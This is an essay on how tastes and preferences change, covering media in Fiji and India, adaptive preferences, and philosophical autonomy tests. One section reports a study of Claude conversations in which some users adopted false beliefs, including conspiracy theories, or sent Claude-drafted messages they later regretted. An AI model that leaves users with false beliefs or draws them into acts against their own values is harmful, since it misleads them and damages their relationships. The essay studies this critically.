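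It is hard to know how much weight to give the girls' enthusiasm. Becker doubts that all of them realised they were using television characters as models, and thinks they had little experience of viewing such images critically. One girl wondered whether what she saw on television was true. Their approval was therefore not informed and carefully considered. The change itself may also have produced their approval, since a girl who has learned to admire thin actresses will tend to welcome her own wish to be thin.

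Some of the girls may not have come to value being slim for its own sake. A girl who wants to lose weight only because she thinks the airline hires slim women would presumably stop wanting to if the airline changed its policy. Others seem to have internalized the new ideal. One said she sometimes wanted to cry when her friends talked about her weight.

Some of what the girls in Nadroga watched was meant to persuade viewers, so it wasn't cultural exposure in the strict sense. The producers of the imported dramas presumably gave no thought to these girls, but advertisers made the commercials for exercise machines to sell the machines. The girls talked about both and didn't seem to find the commercials more objectionable. One girl praised American television for its advertisements on losing weight and wanted to own a machine.

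People may also be unable to identify what changed them. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, 2011) found that exposure to media through a girl's social network was associated with eating problems independently of her direct exposure. A girl who rarely watched television could pick up the new ideal from friends who did, and would then have no reason to mention television when asked about that ideal.

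The Fijian results may not apply everywhere. *Eating disorders, body image and media exposure among adolescent girls*, a study of 696 girls and young women in rural Burkina Faso, found that most wanted to be larger. Those with more exposure to media wanted thinner bodies than the others, but they did not have more symptoms of anorexia. Media may change people's ideal body without making them ill, or its effects may be stronger in some places than in others.

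### Pills and other people's plans

Most people would probably refuse an overnight change in their tastes, and research on drugs offers some support for that guess. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve their abilities and traits. They were much more reluctant to take drugs for traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with other people, than for less fundamental ones, such as memory.

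People seem to have been reluctant because they were protecting their identity. A dislike of drugs alone doesn't explain the reluctance, since they were more willing to take the pill for memory. Moral disapproval doesn't explain it well either, because people's moral views strongly predicted whether they wanted an enhancement to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

However, this reluctance depended on wording. When an advertisement said the same drug would enable people to be who they were, rather than enhance them, they became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred changing less fundamental ones. A company selling a personality change, or a cult trying to change how Elsa feels about jazz, could therefore reduce resistance by telling people they would become more themselves.

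These were hypothetical choices about traits, and musical taste may matter less to people's sense of who they are. The participants were also choosing for themselves, whereas the cult chose for Elsa. *Manipulating Morality* (Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, 2015) examined how people judge someone whom another person has influenced. In the study's stories, someone does wrong in a situation that a third party brought about. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had intended the wrong act.

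For example, suppose a man loses his job and then steals to pay his rent. His employer may have dismissed him to save money or so that he would steal. The man has the same need and makes the same choice in both cases, but on Phillips and Shaw's account people would tend to blame him less in the second, because they would see the employer as controlling him. The effect appeared only if the person did exactly what the third party intended. Further experiments indicated that participants were not just dividing a fixed amount of blame, or assuming that the person was under more pressure.

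The result suggests that an outsider's intention affects how far people see an action as someone's own. It doesn't directly explain why people object to what happened to Elsa, because blame for a wrong act is different from disapproval of a new taste. But if intention affects how people see tastes too, they should regard Elsa's love of jazz as less her own than Daniel's, because the cult specifically intended her to love jazz. Finley's case would depend on what people believed about the platform. If they thought it was designed only to keep Finley watching, and that cookery videos would have served equally well, they might treat the new taste as Finley's own, because it only loosely matches what the platform was designed to do.

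### A month without Facebook

People can judge an influence better if they have also lived without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average person. The group followed the news less closely and became slightly happier. After the four weeks, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group.

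These people did not go straight back to their old habits, which suggests that they may not have fully endorsed them, and would have chosen to use Facebook less if they had had more experience of life without it. But a month away weakens a habit whether or not it was a good one, and someone who has taken up a new activity, such as singing in a choir, has less time for Facebook. Most of the earlier use also came back, so the experiment does not support the idea that people were only waiting for a chance to quit.

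The break tested how much people wanted to use Facebook, not whether they approved of tastes they had acquired there. A user might cut her time on Facebook by a fifth and still be glad that it introduced her to jazz.

### What users of Claude approve and regret

In conversations with a chatbot, users sometimes express approval and later express regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

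The researchers looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, in which users handed moral judgements over to Claude, or in which users had Claude decide or carry out actions that ought to express their own values. For example, a man might ask whether his girlfriend is a bad person and accept the answer, or send her a message that Claude wrote. None of these is strictly a change of taste. Handing over moral judgements comes closest, because someone who does it often enough could end up with values he would not otherwise have reached.

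Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Users were seldom passive. When moral judgements were involved, they nearly always asked for Claude's verdict, and they rarely disputed it. Sharma and colleagues worry that people may end up with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values, though they don't think it is always wrong to defer to someone else's judgement.

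Researchers can't see a person's values in a transcript, so they looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as regret. In 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, users had apparently acted against their own values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and then wished they hadn't. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. In 0.048 percent, or about 720 conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, in some cases elaborate conspiracy theories, and most said they still believed them and expressed no regret. The researchers found no user in this sample who showed signs of having adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

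To find out what users thought at the time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false, but well below average when there were signs that the user had made judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own.

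That last result is partly a product of the method, so it doesn't clearly show that people can tell when a machine has led them away from their own values. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and someone who has just told Claude that he regrets following its advice is unlikely to click thumbs up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. These users gave good ratings even though something had apparently gone wrong, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

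High ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky answers, because each rating covered a whole conversation and users weren't shown a more cautious answer for comparison. People who rate conversations also aren't representative of all users. The regret figures miss anyone who didn't express regret in the same conversation. A woman who sent the message, lost a friend over it, and realized three months later what had happened would count as a satisfied user. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound.

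Regret is not a perfect guide either. Many of the messages users regretted had led to quarrels or to the other person blocking them. One man complained that "it wasn't me", but if his girlfriend had answered warmly, he might have felt that Claude had found the words he was looking for. His complaint may be partly about how things turned out.

### Why people misjudge their own changes

People also tend to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten. In one of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see a band today that had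 been their favourite ten years earlier.

Faulty memory could explain part of the general pattern, if people exaggerate how different they used to be. It explains the concert prices less well, because those depend on what people will pay, not on how much they think they have changed.

The illusion makes it harder to interpret what people say in advance. Someone who refuses a pill because it would change her personality may be comparing it with a future in which she stays the same, which is not one of her options. Someone who happily agrees to a personalised feed may do so because she doesn't expect it to affect her. Underestimating how much they will change can therefore make people either too cautious or not cautious enough.

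Another bias affects how people judge a change after it has happened. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad. What they consider good depends on their own values, so people with different moral views can disagree about who somebody really is even when they agree on the facts. If a man neglected his children and then became a devoted father, most people would say that his real self had emerged. If he was devoted first and neglectful later, they would be more inclined to say that something had led him away from who he really was.

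The experiments mainly tested how people judge others. If people judge themselves the same way, "that wasn't really me" is weak evidence about how a change came about, because it may only mean that the speaker dislikes the result. Likewise, someone who enjoys her new life abroad may say that the move helped her find out who she was, even if it made her into someone new. This could explain some of the clarity that Adam and colleagues measured. It is less likely to explain their fifth study, since classmates and coworkers would have had to make the same mistake.

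The bias also affects how people compare causes of preference change. People who condemn an app for giving someone a taste for gambling may mostly be condemning gambling rather than the app's influence.

### Asking whether a change was wise

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked people more directly about changes in what someone cares about. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and asked what an AI model should consider when answering three divisive questions, including one about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant to find the value behind their answer. Participants then read short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser.

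The researchers combined these judgements to map which values people thought improved on which others. About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The study provides more than an opinion poll because participants had to consider a particular change and its direction.

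But whether someone has become wiser depends mostly on the value she ends up with, so people might well say that a cult had made a selfish man wiser and still condemn the cult. Participants may also call a change wise because the new value resembles their own, as Newman and his co-authors' findings would suggest. And it isn't clear what the question would mean for most tastes. Daniel enjoys his evenings more since he went from films to jazz, but few people would say that the change made him wiser.

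All three researchers also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It calls for ways of describing values that separate changes people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking of options can't make this distinction. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to the people around her. Surveys that record only what people prefer before and after a change have the same limitation.

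Their proposal gives little help with tastes, because it groups them with passing fads and addictions as "other signals", separate from values such as love and responsibility. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a company from mistaking compulsive scrolling for friendship. But a taste can come from reflection or from manipulation, and a person may care a great deal about which.

### The same taste from different causes

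None of these studies shows whether people mind a new taste more if a machine caused it. Phillips and Shaw came closest to isolating a cause, but they asked about wrong acts rather than tastes, and only about human influence. A direct test would use four versions of a story about a woman who comes to love jazz over six weeks, and change only the reason. In the first, she hears it through the wall from her neighbour's flat. In the second, the neighbour plays it because he has secretly decided to make her love it. In the third, an app recommends jazz because she keeps clicking on it, and in the fourth, the app picks jazz because people who love it spend more time on the app.

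The test needs all four versions to distinguish an objection to machines from an objection to planned changes of taste. Suppose 80 percent of people accepted the change when the neighbour had no plan, and 50 percent accepted it when the app selected for it. With only those two results, people might seem hostile to machines. If only 50 percent also accepted it from the neighbour who planned it, and 80 percent accepted it from the app that just followed her clicks, people would be objecting to the plan, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

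## Preferences fitted to limited options

In all four versions of the jazz story, the woman's taste changes because something new enters her life. Tastes can also change because something is out of reach. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster (1982) used the fox in *Sour grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the few options they have.

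Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism which holds that policy should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. On that view, nobody loses anything if the farmer fences off the grapes, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to fence them off.

### Behind one's back, or on purpose

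Taken literally, the fable is about a mistaken belief that the fox could correct by tasting the grapes. Elster is more interested in a fox who no longer cares for sweet grapes. He makes the same distinction with someone who fails to get a promotion. She has misread the situation if she tells herself that her superiors fear her ability, but her preference has changed if she comes to feel that the top job isn't worth having.

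She could also decide to build a life around the free time that her less prestigious job allows. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with the Stoics and Buddhists. The planner knows that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire to want something else. In adaptive preference formation, by contrast, the change happens "behind my back". Wanting what one can't have is unpleasant, and something like a drive relieves the tension without the person deciding anything.

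Elster thinks the results of adaptation and planning often differ too. Adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while planners try to find more to like in what they can have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so people end up wanting less than they could get. But he accepts that in general one can only tell the two apart by finding out how the want was formed.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, proposes that character planning also differs from sour grapes in leaving a person with coherent preferences. For example, the disappointed employee may say that the top job is worthless but still envy everyone who has one and hope that her daughter gets one. Her view of the job doesn't fit with the rest of what she wants. Such incoherence is most useful as a sign of sour grapes when the disappointment is recent. Someone who has never had a chance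 of a better job may have fitted all her wants to that fact, so they could be coherent.

### From the village to the city and back

Elster takes a harder case from the economist Amartya Sen. A farm labourer could earn more in a city factory but prefers to stay in the countryside. Sen observed that people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience, so a labourer who is reluctant to move won't necessarily dislike the city for ever. Elster asks what it would mean if the labourer moved and changed his mind.

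Suppose a woman who prefers village life moves to a city for work and after three years prefers the city. She then returns to the village to look after her parents. If she settles in again and still prefers the city, Elster would take this as a sign that she learned something in the city. If she comes to prefer the village again, her preference seems to follow whatever is available, which suggests habituation and resignation.

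Elster acknowledges that the test can go wrong in both directions. Addictions can also persist after a person's circumstances change back, and people can lose a preference they acquired by learning. How long to wait is also unclear. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that Americans who move between states keep some of their old grocery habits for decades, so a habit of city life could survive several years in the village and be mistaken for knowledge. The woman will also have grown older, and may like the village better because she now has children who can play outside.

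If her preference does follow her location, a government can't use it to decide whether to help her move. She would prefer the village while living there and the city once she had moved. Elster would give more weight to people who know both, and he considers letting everyone try the alternatives before committing. But he worries that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make better-informed choices but have "less substance as persons".

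He tentatively suggests a further test, which doesn't require a return journey. When someone's options change, she may stop caring about a difference that used to matter to her, or start caring about one that didn't. But she shouldn't reverse a ranking. In symbols, let P₁ stand for what she strictly prefers when her options are S₁, and P₂ for what she strictly prefers when they are S₂. Then there should be no x and y such that

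x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster also describes a man who, while free, would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would most like to be a guard and least like to be a prisoner. Elster takes this reversed ranking of prisoner and guard as evidence that the camp has shaped the man's wants in a way that isn't autonomous.

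Learning can also reverse a ranking. Elster describes a labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer mechanised farming, which he used to rank last, and counts this as failing the test. But the labourer may have worked with machines in a factory and learned how much easier they are on his back. The reversal is a reason to find out why his ranking changed, but it doesn't show by itself that he adapted.

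### The case for discounting

Sen argued that people who have been poor for a long time learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for what they can't get. A survey of their satisfaction can make severe deprivation look tolerable. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of how well someone's life is going.

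The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument about poor working women in India whose husbands beat them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, one of them, Vasanti, regarded the abuse as painful and bad, but also as "a part of women's lot in life". Unlike the fox, Vasanti doesn't think what she lacks is worthless. Nussbaum attributes her attitude to lifelong habituation, so Vasanti may never have had higher expectations to give up. Elster's comparisons are hard to apply to someone who has no earlier preference from a time of wider options.

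Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are bad guides to policy. She proposes a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, and keeps items on it that many women have not asked for. The argument is strong when people have asked for very little. If a village council asked women whether they wanted a refuge from violent husbands, and most said no because they couldn't imagine using one, it would be wrong to treat the vote as proof that they didn't need it.

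But discounting such preferences can also silence people. If officials may ignore what poor women say because poverty shaped their wants, the women lose their say because they are poor. Almost everyone's wants are also fitted to their options to some extent. For example, a short man might give up on professional basketball at fifteen and come to love chess, and that preference doesn't need correcting.

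### What a person would endorse

In a 2009 article, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences like the chess player's are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal determines which ones. On this view, if the chess player thinks about his preference and is content with it, it is a good guide to what he should do, even though he has it partly because he is short.

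Bruckner admits that it is hard to say what kind of reflection should count. If any reflection will do, people can endorse preferences that contradict each other. If they need full information about every alternative, hardly anyone will qualify. Vasanti's case raises a further problem, since habit may have shaped her standards as well as her expectations. She might reflect and conclude that a good wife puts up with abuse.

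Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, partly addresses this by saying that reflection should cover how a preference was formed as well as what is preferred. Vasanti would then have to consider whether she accepts having come to tolerate the beatings because she had nowhere else to go. That question is more searching than whether she tolerates them, and she might well answer it differently. Bruckner also argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influences. Both philosophers discuss someone who learns what really caused her liking for ice cream and keeps it anyway, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that liking.

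Bruckner's answer seems right for trivial tastes. For a woman whose husband beats her, whether it is right depends heavily on how far reflection can take her from what she has always been taught. If she has never met a woman who left her husband, she may reflect for a long time without considering that she could leave.

### What a person needs to live well

The philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders should instead start by asking whether a person's preference is compatible with basic flourishing, meaning the health, safety, education and other things needed for a minimally decent life. If it isn't, and the person formed it in bad conditions, outsiders have grounds to suspect that the person would want something else in better ones. They should then talk with the person before they act. Khader's approach is called "deliberative perfectionism" because it relies on a view of what is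 good for people and requires deliberation with those it concerns.

Deliberation matters because women in the same situation can have different reasons for what they do. Suppose two women always eat last and eat least. One thinks she deserves less food than her husband. The other doesn't, but she knows her husband will let her keep her earnings if she doesn't challenge him at dinner. A campaign to raise women's self-respect might help the first woman but would not help the second, who needs more bargaining power. Khader (2020) stresses that oppressed people face pressure to internalise the norms that oppress them, but also negotiate and resist. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports her approach but argues that writers on development use "adaptive preferences" for several different states of mind, and that aid workers need to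 know which one they are dealing with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a real case of this kind from Uma Narayan's work. Women in the Sufi Pirzadi community in India live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They say openly that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but also that it shows their modesty and gives them higher standing than other Muslim women. They are clearly not deceiving themselves about the disadvantages. An outsider following Khader could still be concerned about the lost education, but would ask the women how they might get it without giving up their standing.

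One objection is that somebody has to decide what flourishing requires, and a foreign aid agency may use its own culture's answer. Khader responds by keeping the standard minimal and working it out with people from many cultures. This is more convincing for hunger and violence than for modesty. Her approach also helps little with most tastes, since liking jazz and liking films are both compatible with flourishing.

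### Cable television in Indian villages

Contact with a culture can produce adaptive preferences, because a culture often limits people's options and people learn from it to expect no more. Vasanti presumably learned what marriage was like from people around her. Contact with a different culture can undo the adaptation by showing that women elsewhere live differently, but it can also bring new pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes an example of a successful American student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea of "the right look". Some feminist writers count her desire as adaptive, although she isn't short of options in the way Vasanti is.

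*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) examines how women's attitudes changed when cable television reached villages in rural India. It uses surveys that followed the same individuals over three years. Cable arrived in some villages but not others during that time, so the two economists could compare how attitudes changed in each.

After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy, according to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a summary from an American economic research organisation. In the working paper that preceded the article, Jensen and Oster reported that more girls enrolled in school and that women had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births. Some effects were as large as the usual difference between women whose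 schooling differs by about five years. Rural attitudes towards women moved much closer to urban ones.

The comparison with schooling shows that the effects were large, but not that a television can replace five years of school, since women with more schooling also tend to differ in other ways, such as their parents' wealth.

Villages didn't get cable at random, so those that were already changing may have got it sooner. Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends don't explain their results. The women also reported their attitudes to an interviewer and, like the viewers of *MTV Shuga*, may just have learned which answer sounds respectable.

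Iversen and Palmer-Jones later reanalysed the data in *All You Need is Cable TV?* They could mostly reproduce the original results with Jensen and Oster's data and code, but they found that cable had no effect on women without education. When they combined the survey questions in a way they thought had a better theoretical basis, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also found errors and questionable assumptions in how the original study measured school enrolment, and worried that researchers could not reliably detect effects of this kind with the data. There is also some doubt about whether son preference was related to cable.

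The result for uneducated women matters here because they probably had the fewest options. Seeing a different life on television may change what a woman wants only if she can imagine some way to reach it. These women may also have watched less, or had trouble following the programmes. If the data are too weak to detect moderate effects reliably, cable may have changed their attitudes without the analysis showing it.

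### Freer, or only differently caused

The best argument that the new attitudes are freer comes from Elster's distinction between readaptation and release. A person who readapts fits her wants to a new set of options, so that what she most wants is again something she can have, while a person released from adaptation wants something she can't have. Cable television doesn't give a woman her own income or a safe place to stay. If she now thinks her husband is wrong to hit her, but he still does and she still can't leave, her wants go beyond her options, so they can't be the result of resigning herself to those options.

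Elster accepts that release may make her less satisfied. His example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, which may have raised people's wants faster than their incomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people valued their lives at 7 before it, and would have valued industrial life at only 5. Afterwards they value industrial life at 6 and their old life at 3. They wouldn't go back, but they are less satisfied than they were. Under Pettigrew's rule of averaging across selves, they shouldn't industrialise, whatever weight each self gets, because any average of 5 and 6 is below 7. Elster thinks this can't always be right, since the same reasoning would favour keeping people content with tranquillisers. He thinks some loss of satisfaction can be worth it if people's wants become their own.

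The best argument on the other side is that television is just another cause of what people want. Village women learned from their neighbours to accept wife-beating, and later learned from television dramas to reject it. If the dramas had promoted obedience, they might have made the women more tolerant of violence and left them just as sure of themselves. In Fiji, some schoolgirls who admired the heroines of imported dramas also came to despise their own bodies. Elster himself says that a want not produced by necessity may still come from some other disreputable mechanism. A want is therefore not autonomous merely because it is no longer adapted to limited options.

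This second argument is right that watching television doesn't make anyone free. But it leaves out that, after cable arrived, the women knew of two ways for a husband to behave and could compare the husbands on screen with those next door. That is a gain, though a smaller one if the programmes were so appealing that viewers didn't stop to compare. A version of Elster's return journey would help to settle how much the women had learned. If a village lost cable for several years and the women still condemned wife-beating, and could explain why to a neighbour who disagreed, it would be hard to argue that television had only replaced one habit with another.

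Son preference is a less clear case. Parents may want a son because they expect sons to support them in old age and daughters to join their husbands' families. If so, the preference is a response to family arrangements that few programmes would change. A woman who stops wanting a son may have come to value girls more for their own sake, or her basic wants may be the same as before and she has learned that daughters in the city earn money and send some of it home.

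Khader's approach would let an outsider welcome the new attitudes to violence without deciding whether they are freer than the old ones, because people can't flourish while being beaten. It wouldn't help with a villager who prefers film songs to the ones her grandmother sings after a year of watching cable. Elster's account is more useful there. If she knows she is free to listen to either, lack of choice can't explain her preference, so the new taste isn't adaptive. Her daughter's preference for film songs may be adaptive if nobody in the village still sings the old songs.

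## Tests of how a preference was formed

The villager who prefers film songs can listen to either kind, so by Elster's account nothing is wrong with her taste. But his account doesn't explain what is wrong with Elsa's taste, since her love of jazz didn't come from a lack of other music. Other philosophers have proposed tests that apply to any preference, however many options the person had. Daniel is one of the few people for whom four of these tests give the same result.

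### What each test requires

The philosopher John Christman accepts that everyone's wants come from outside influences. "No person is self-made," he writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), so a theory of autonomy has to separate acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be caused by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

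Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. In the 2009 version, quoted in full in Quante's *Autonomous by Default* (2013), we imagine the person reflecting at length, under a variety of conditions and again without distortion, on a value and how she came to have it. She passes unless she would then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Daniel doesn't have to actually reflect this way, as long as he wouldn't feel alienated if he did. Christman wrote this version for "basic organizing values and commitments", which may not include a mild liking for jazz but probably include one that fills someone's evenings.

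Alfred Mele's test concerns the process itself. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he secretly hires experts to find out what drives Ann and give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new way of life.

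According to Mele, the experts bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values. Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) explains that Mele counts a value as compelled if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities, and that bypassing leaves her practically unable to shed it. The value isn't compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has, or once had, other values that would support it, provided those values didn't themselves come from uninvited bypassing that she can't undo.

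Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of technology, proposed a test of manipulation in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, typically through weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes acceptable options.

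Ammann judges a preference change by how far the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening. She offers this criterion only as a starting point. Daniel meets it because he chose to keep listening and could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychology to keep control of the process.

### Six cases

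Three more cases help show how the tests differ. A man who grew up in a remote village loves its spicy food and its brass band, the only food and music he knew until he was eighteen. A refugee fled a war to a country that officials chose for her, and ten years later she loves its bread and sings in a local choir. A woman who finds jazz dull takes a pill that will make her love it by morning. She understands everything known about the pill and nobody pressured her to take it, but nothing can stop the change once she has swallowed it.

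Ammann gave her own verdicts on the three jazz lovers. The other verdicts in the table follow from the wording of the tests, and their authors might dispute some of them.

| Case | Not alienated on learning the history | Assessment not bypassed | Influence not hidden | Self-directed and open to course-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Elsa | Fails, unless her approval survives clear reflection | Fails if she can't shed the taste | Fails for secret methods, passes for open ones | Fails |
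| Finley | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails if the system selected for obsession | Partly passes |
| Childhood in one culture | Usually passes | Passes, but for a poor reason | Mostly passes | Fails |
| Refugee | Usually passes | Passes | Passes | Fails for the move, passes for much of what followed |
| Pill with full consent | Passes | Passes, because she arranged it | Passes | Passes for the decision, fails afterwards |

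### How Elsa might pass

Elsa ought to fail every test, but only Ammann's criterion condemns her case without qualification.

Under Christman's test, the verdict on a woman drugged by a cult depends on how she would react to the full story of what the cult did. If she would be horrified, she fails the test. But a skilled cult might have made her grateful for the drugs. Christman can answer that her gratitude doesn't count because she is still drugged and afraid, but this works only if her approval would fade once she was sober and safe. Christman's own objection to a similar theory is that conditioning can be so fierce that people still identify with a desire after they learn where it came from. He also points out that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life.

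Quante argues that Christman's test is also ambiguous between mild unease and deep alienation, in which a person vehemently rejects a part of herself. Suppose Finley learns how the recommender worked and feels slightly foolish about the shelf of jazz books. If such unease is enough to fail, the test is too demanding for ordinary people, who have mixed feelings about many of their traits. If only deep alienation counts, Finley passes, but so does almost anyone who can maintain a settled sense of who she is. That could include Elsa, since the cult may have given her a very settled sense of who she is.

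Some people are also at odds with themselves in a way that seems entirely their own. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister calls this "authentic alienation" and argues that it is a problem for any theory that makes autonomy depend on endorsement. For example, a man may have been embarrassed for forty years by his love of sentimental ballads. If he stopped being embarrassed, his friends might think he was less himself.

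Under Mele's test, Elsa's taste is compelled only if she can't get rid of it. An online commenter on Ammann's essay claimed, without giving evidence, that a cult does well to retain one percent of its recruits. If former members usually lose the cult's tastes too, many of those tastes were never compelled in Mele's sense. The cult still did something terrible to Elsa even if she could lose the taste, since Mele's condition is about whether a value is a person's own, not whether she was wronged.

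A cult can also do much of its work openly. Elsa's leaders may announce that everyone must love jazz, label the drugs, and explain what happens to members who refuse them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call this coercion, so they can condemn it, but not for hiding anything.

Finley's case is the reverse, because nobody used force but Finley couldn't see much of the process. Finley knew that software was choosing the videos but couldn't easily find out why it chose them. If it favoured jazz because jazz obsessives watch more, it was using something about Finley that Finley didn't know. If it only followed clicks, the verdict is less clear, because people are unaware of many harmless influences on them. For example, the tram company has not wronged a newcomer who has grown fond of the sound of her city's trams.

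### People who never chose

The man from the village fails Ammann's criterion because he didn't choose his childhood and couldn't have redirected it. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with his love of brass bands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of someone who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves. A plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults who aren't seriously ill or living under oppression. Nobody chooses their childhood, so a criterion that rules out unchosen tastes can't be a minimum standard. Ammann could treat it as an ideal that people meet to different degrees, or apply it only to people old enough to direct a change.

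The childhood passes Mele's test because a baby has hardly any capacity to assess values, so there is hardly anything to bypass. This reason is too broad, because it applies equally to a baby born into Elsa's cult.

The important factor seems to be whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question it later. Suppose two families raise their children on nothing but jazz. One answers the children's questions and lets them borrow a neighbour's records, while the other punishes them for asking. Even if the children have identical tastes at eighteen, Christman's test can distinguish the two upbringings, because fear of punishment may stop the second family's children from reflecting. Ammann's criterion can too, if we apply it to the years when the children are old enough to want something else.

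The refugee's case is different because she arrived as an adult, with tastes of her own, and joined the choir by choice, though she hadn't chosen the country. Whether she passes Christman's test depends on how far back the history goes. If it includes the war, she would certainly have resisted it. If it covers only the years in which she came to enjoy the singing, she probably wouldn't have. The shorter history seems the right one to use, since the war explains why she was near a choir but not why she liked it. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, gives a similar example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates how a crotchety old teacher taught it. He lists this as an unsolved problem for his own view, along with the risk that some irrelevant accident could affect how a person would have reacted.

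*Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli, 2016) describes a woman in Nazi Germany who admires the modern art that the regime calls degenerate. She hides her admiration and publicly expresses contempt for the artists. Because the effort exhausts her, or because she fears giving herself away, she develops new habits and may end up with different tastes. Like the refugee, she didn't choose her circumstances. She knows what the regime wants, and nobody has tampered with her brain. But she faces danger if she keeps her old taste, and the refugee does not. If the refugee's new country fined people for singing in their own language, her love of its choirs would look more like this woman's change of taste.

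A person can also pass all four tests with an unimpressive motive. Another of Arielli's examples is an ambitious employee who takes up tennis because his boss plays, and develops a passion for it. He decided to do it, he knows why, and he can stop. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquired Taste* (2018) explains that some people call such tastes inauthentic, partly because they tend to vanish when the reason for them does. It also gives the reply that if he has come to enjoy tennis, his enjoyment is genuine however long it lasts. The employee has done nothing illegitimate, but people like Daniel's story partly because he was curious about the music itself.

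### The pill

The woman who takes the pill assesses nothing between swallowing it and waking up. Mele's test allows this because she arranged the bypassing herself. Christman argues more generally that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. She is only using an unusual means to get what she wants.

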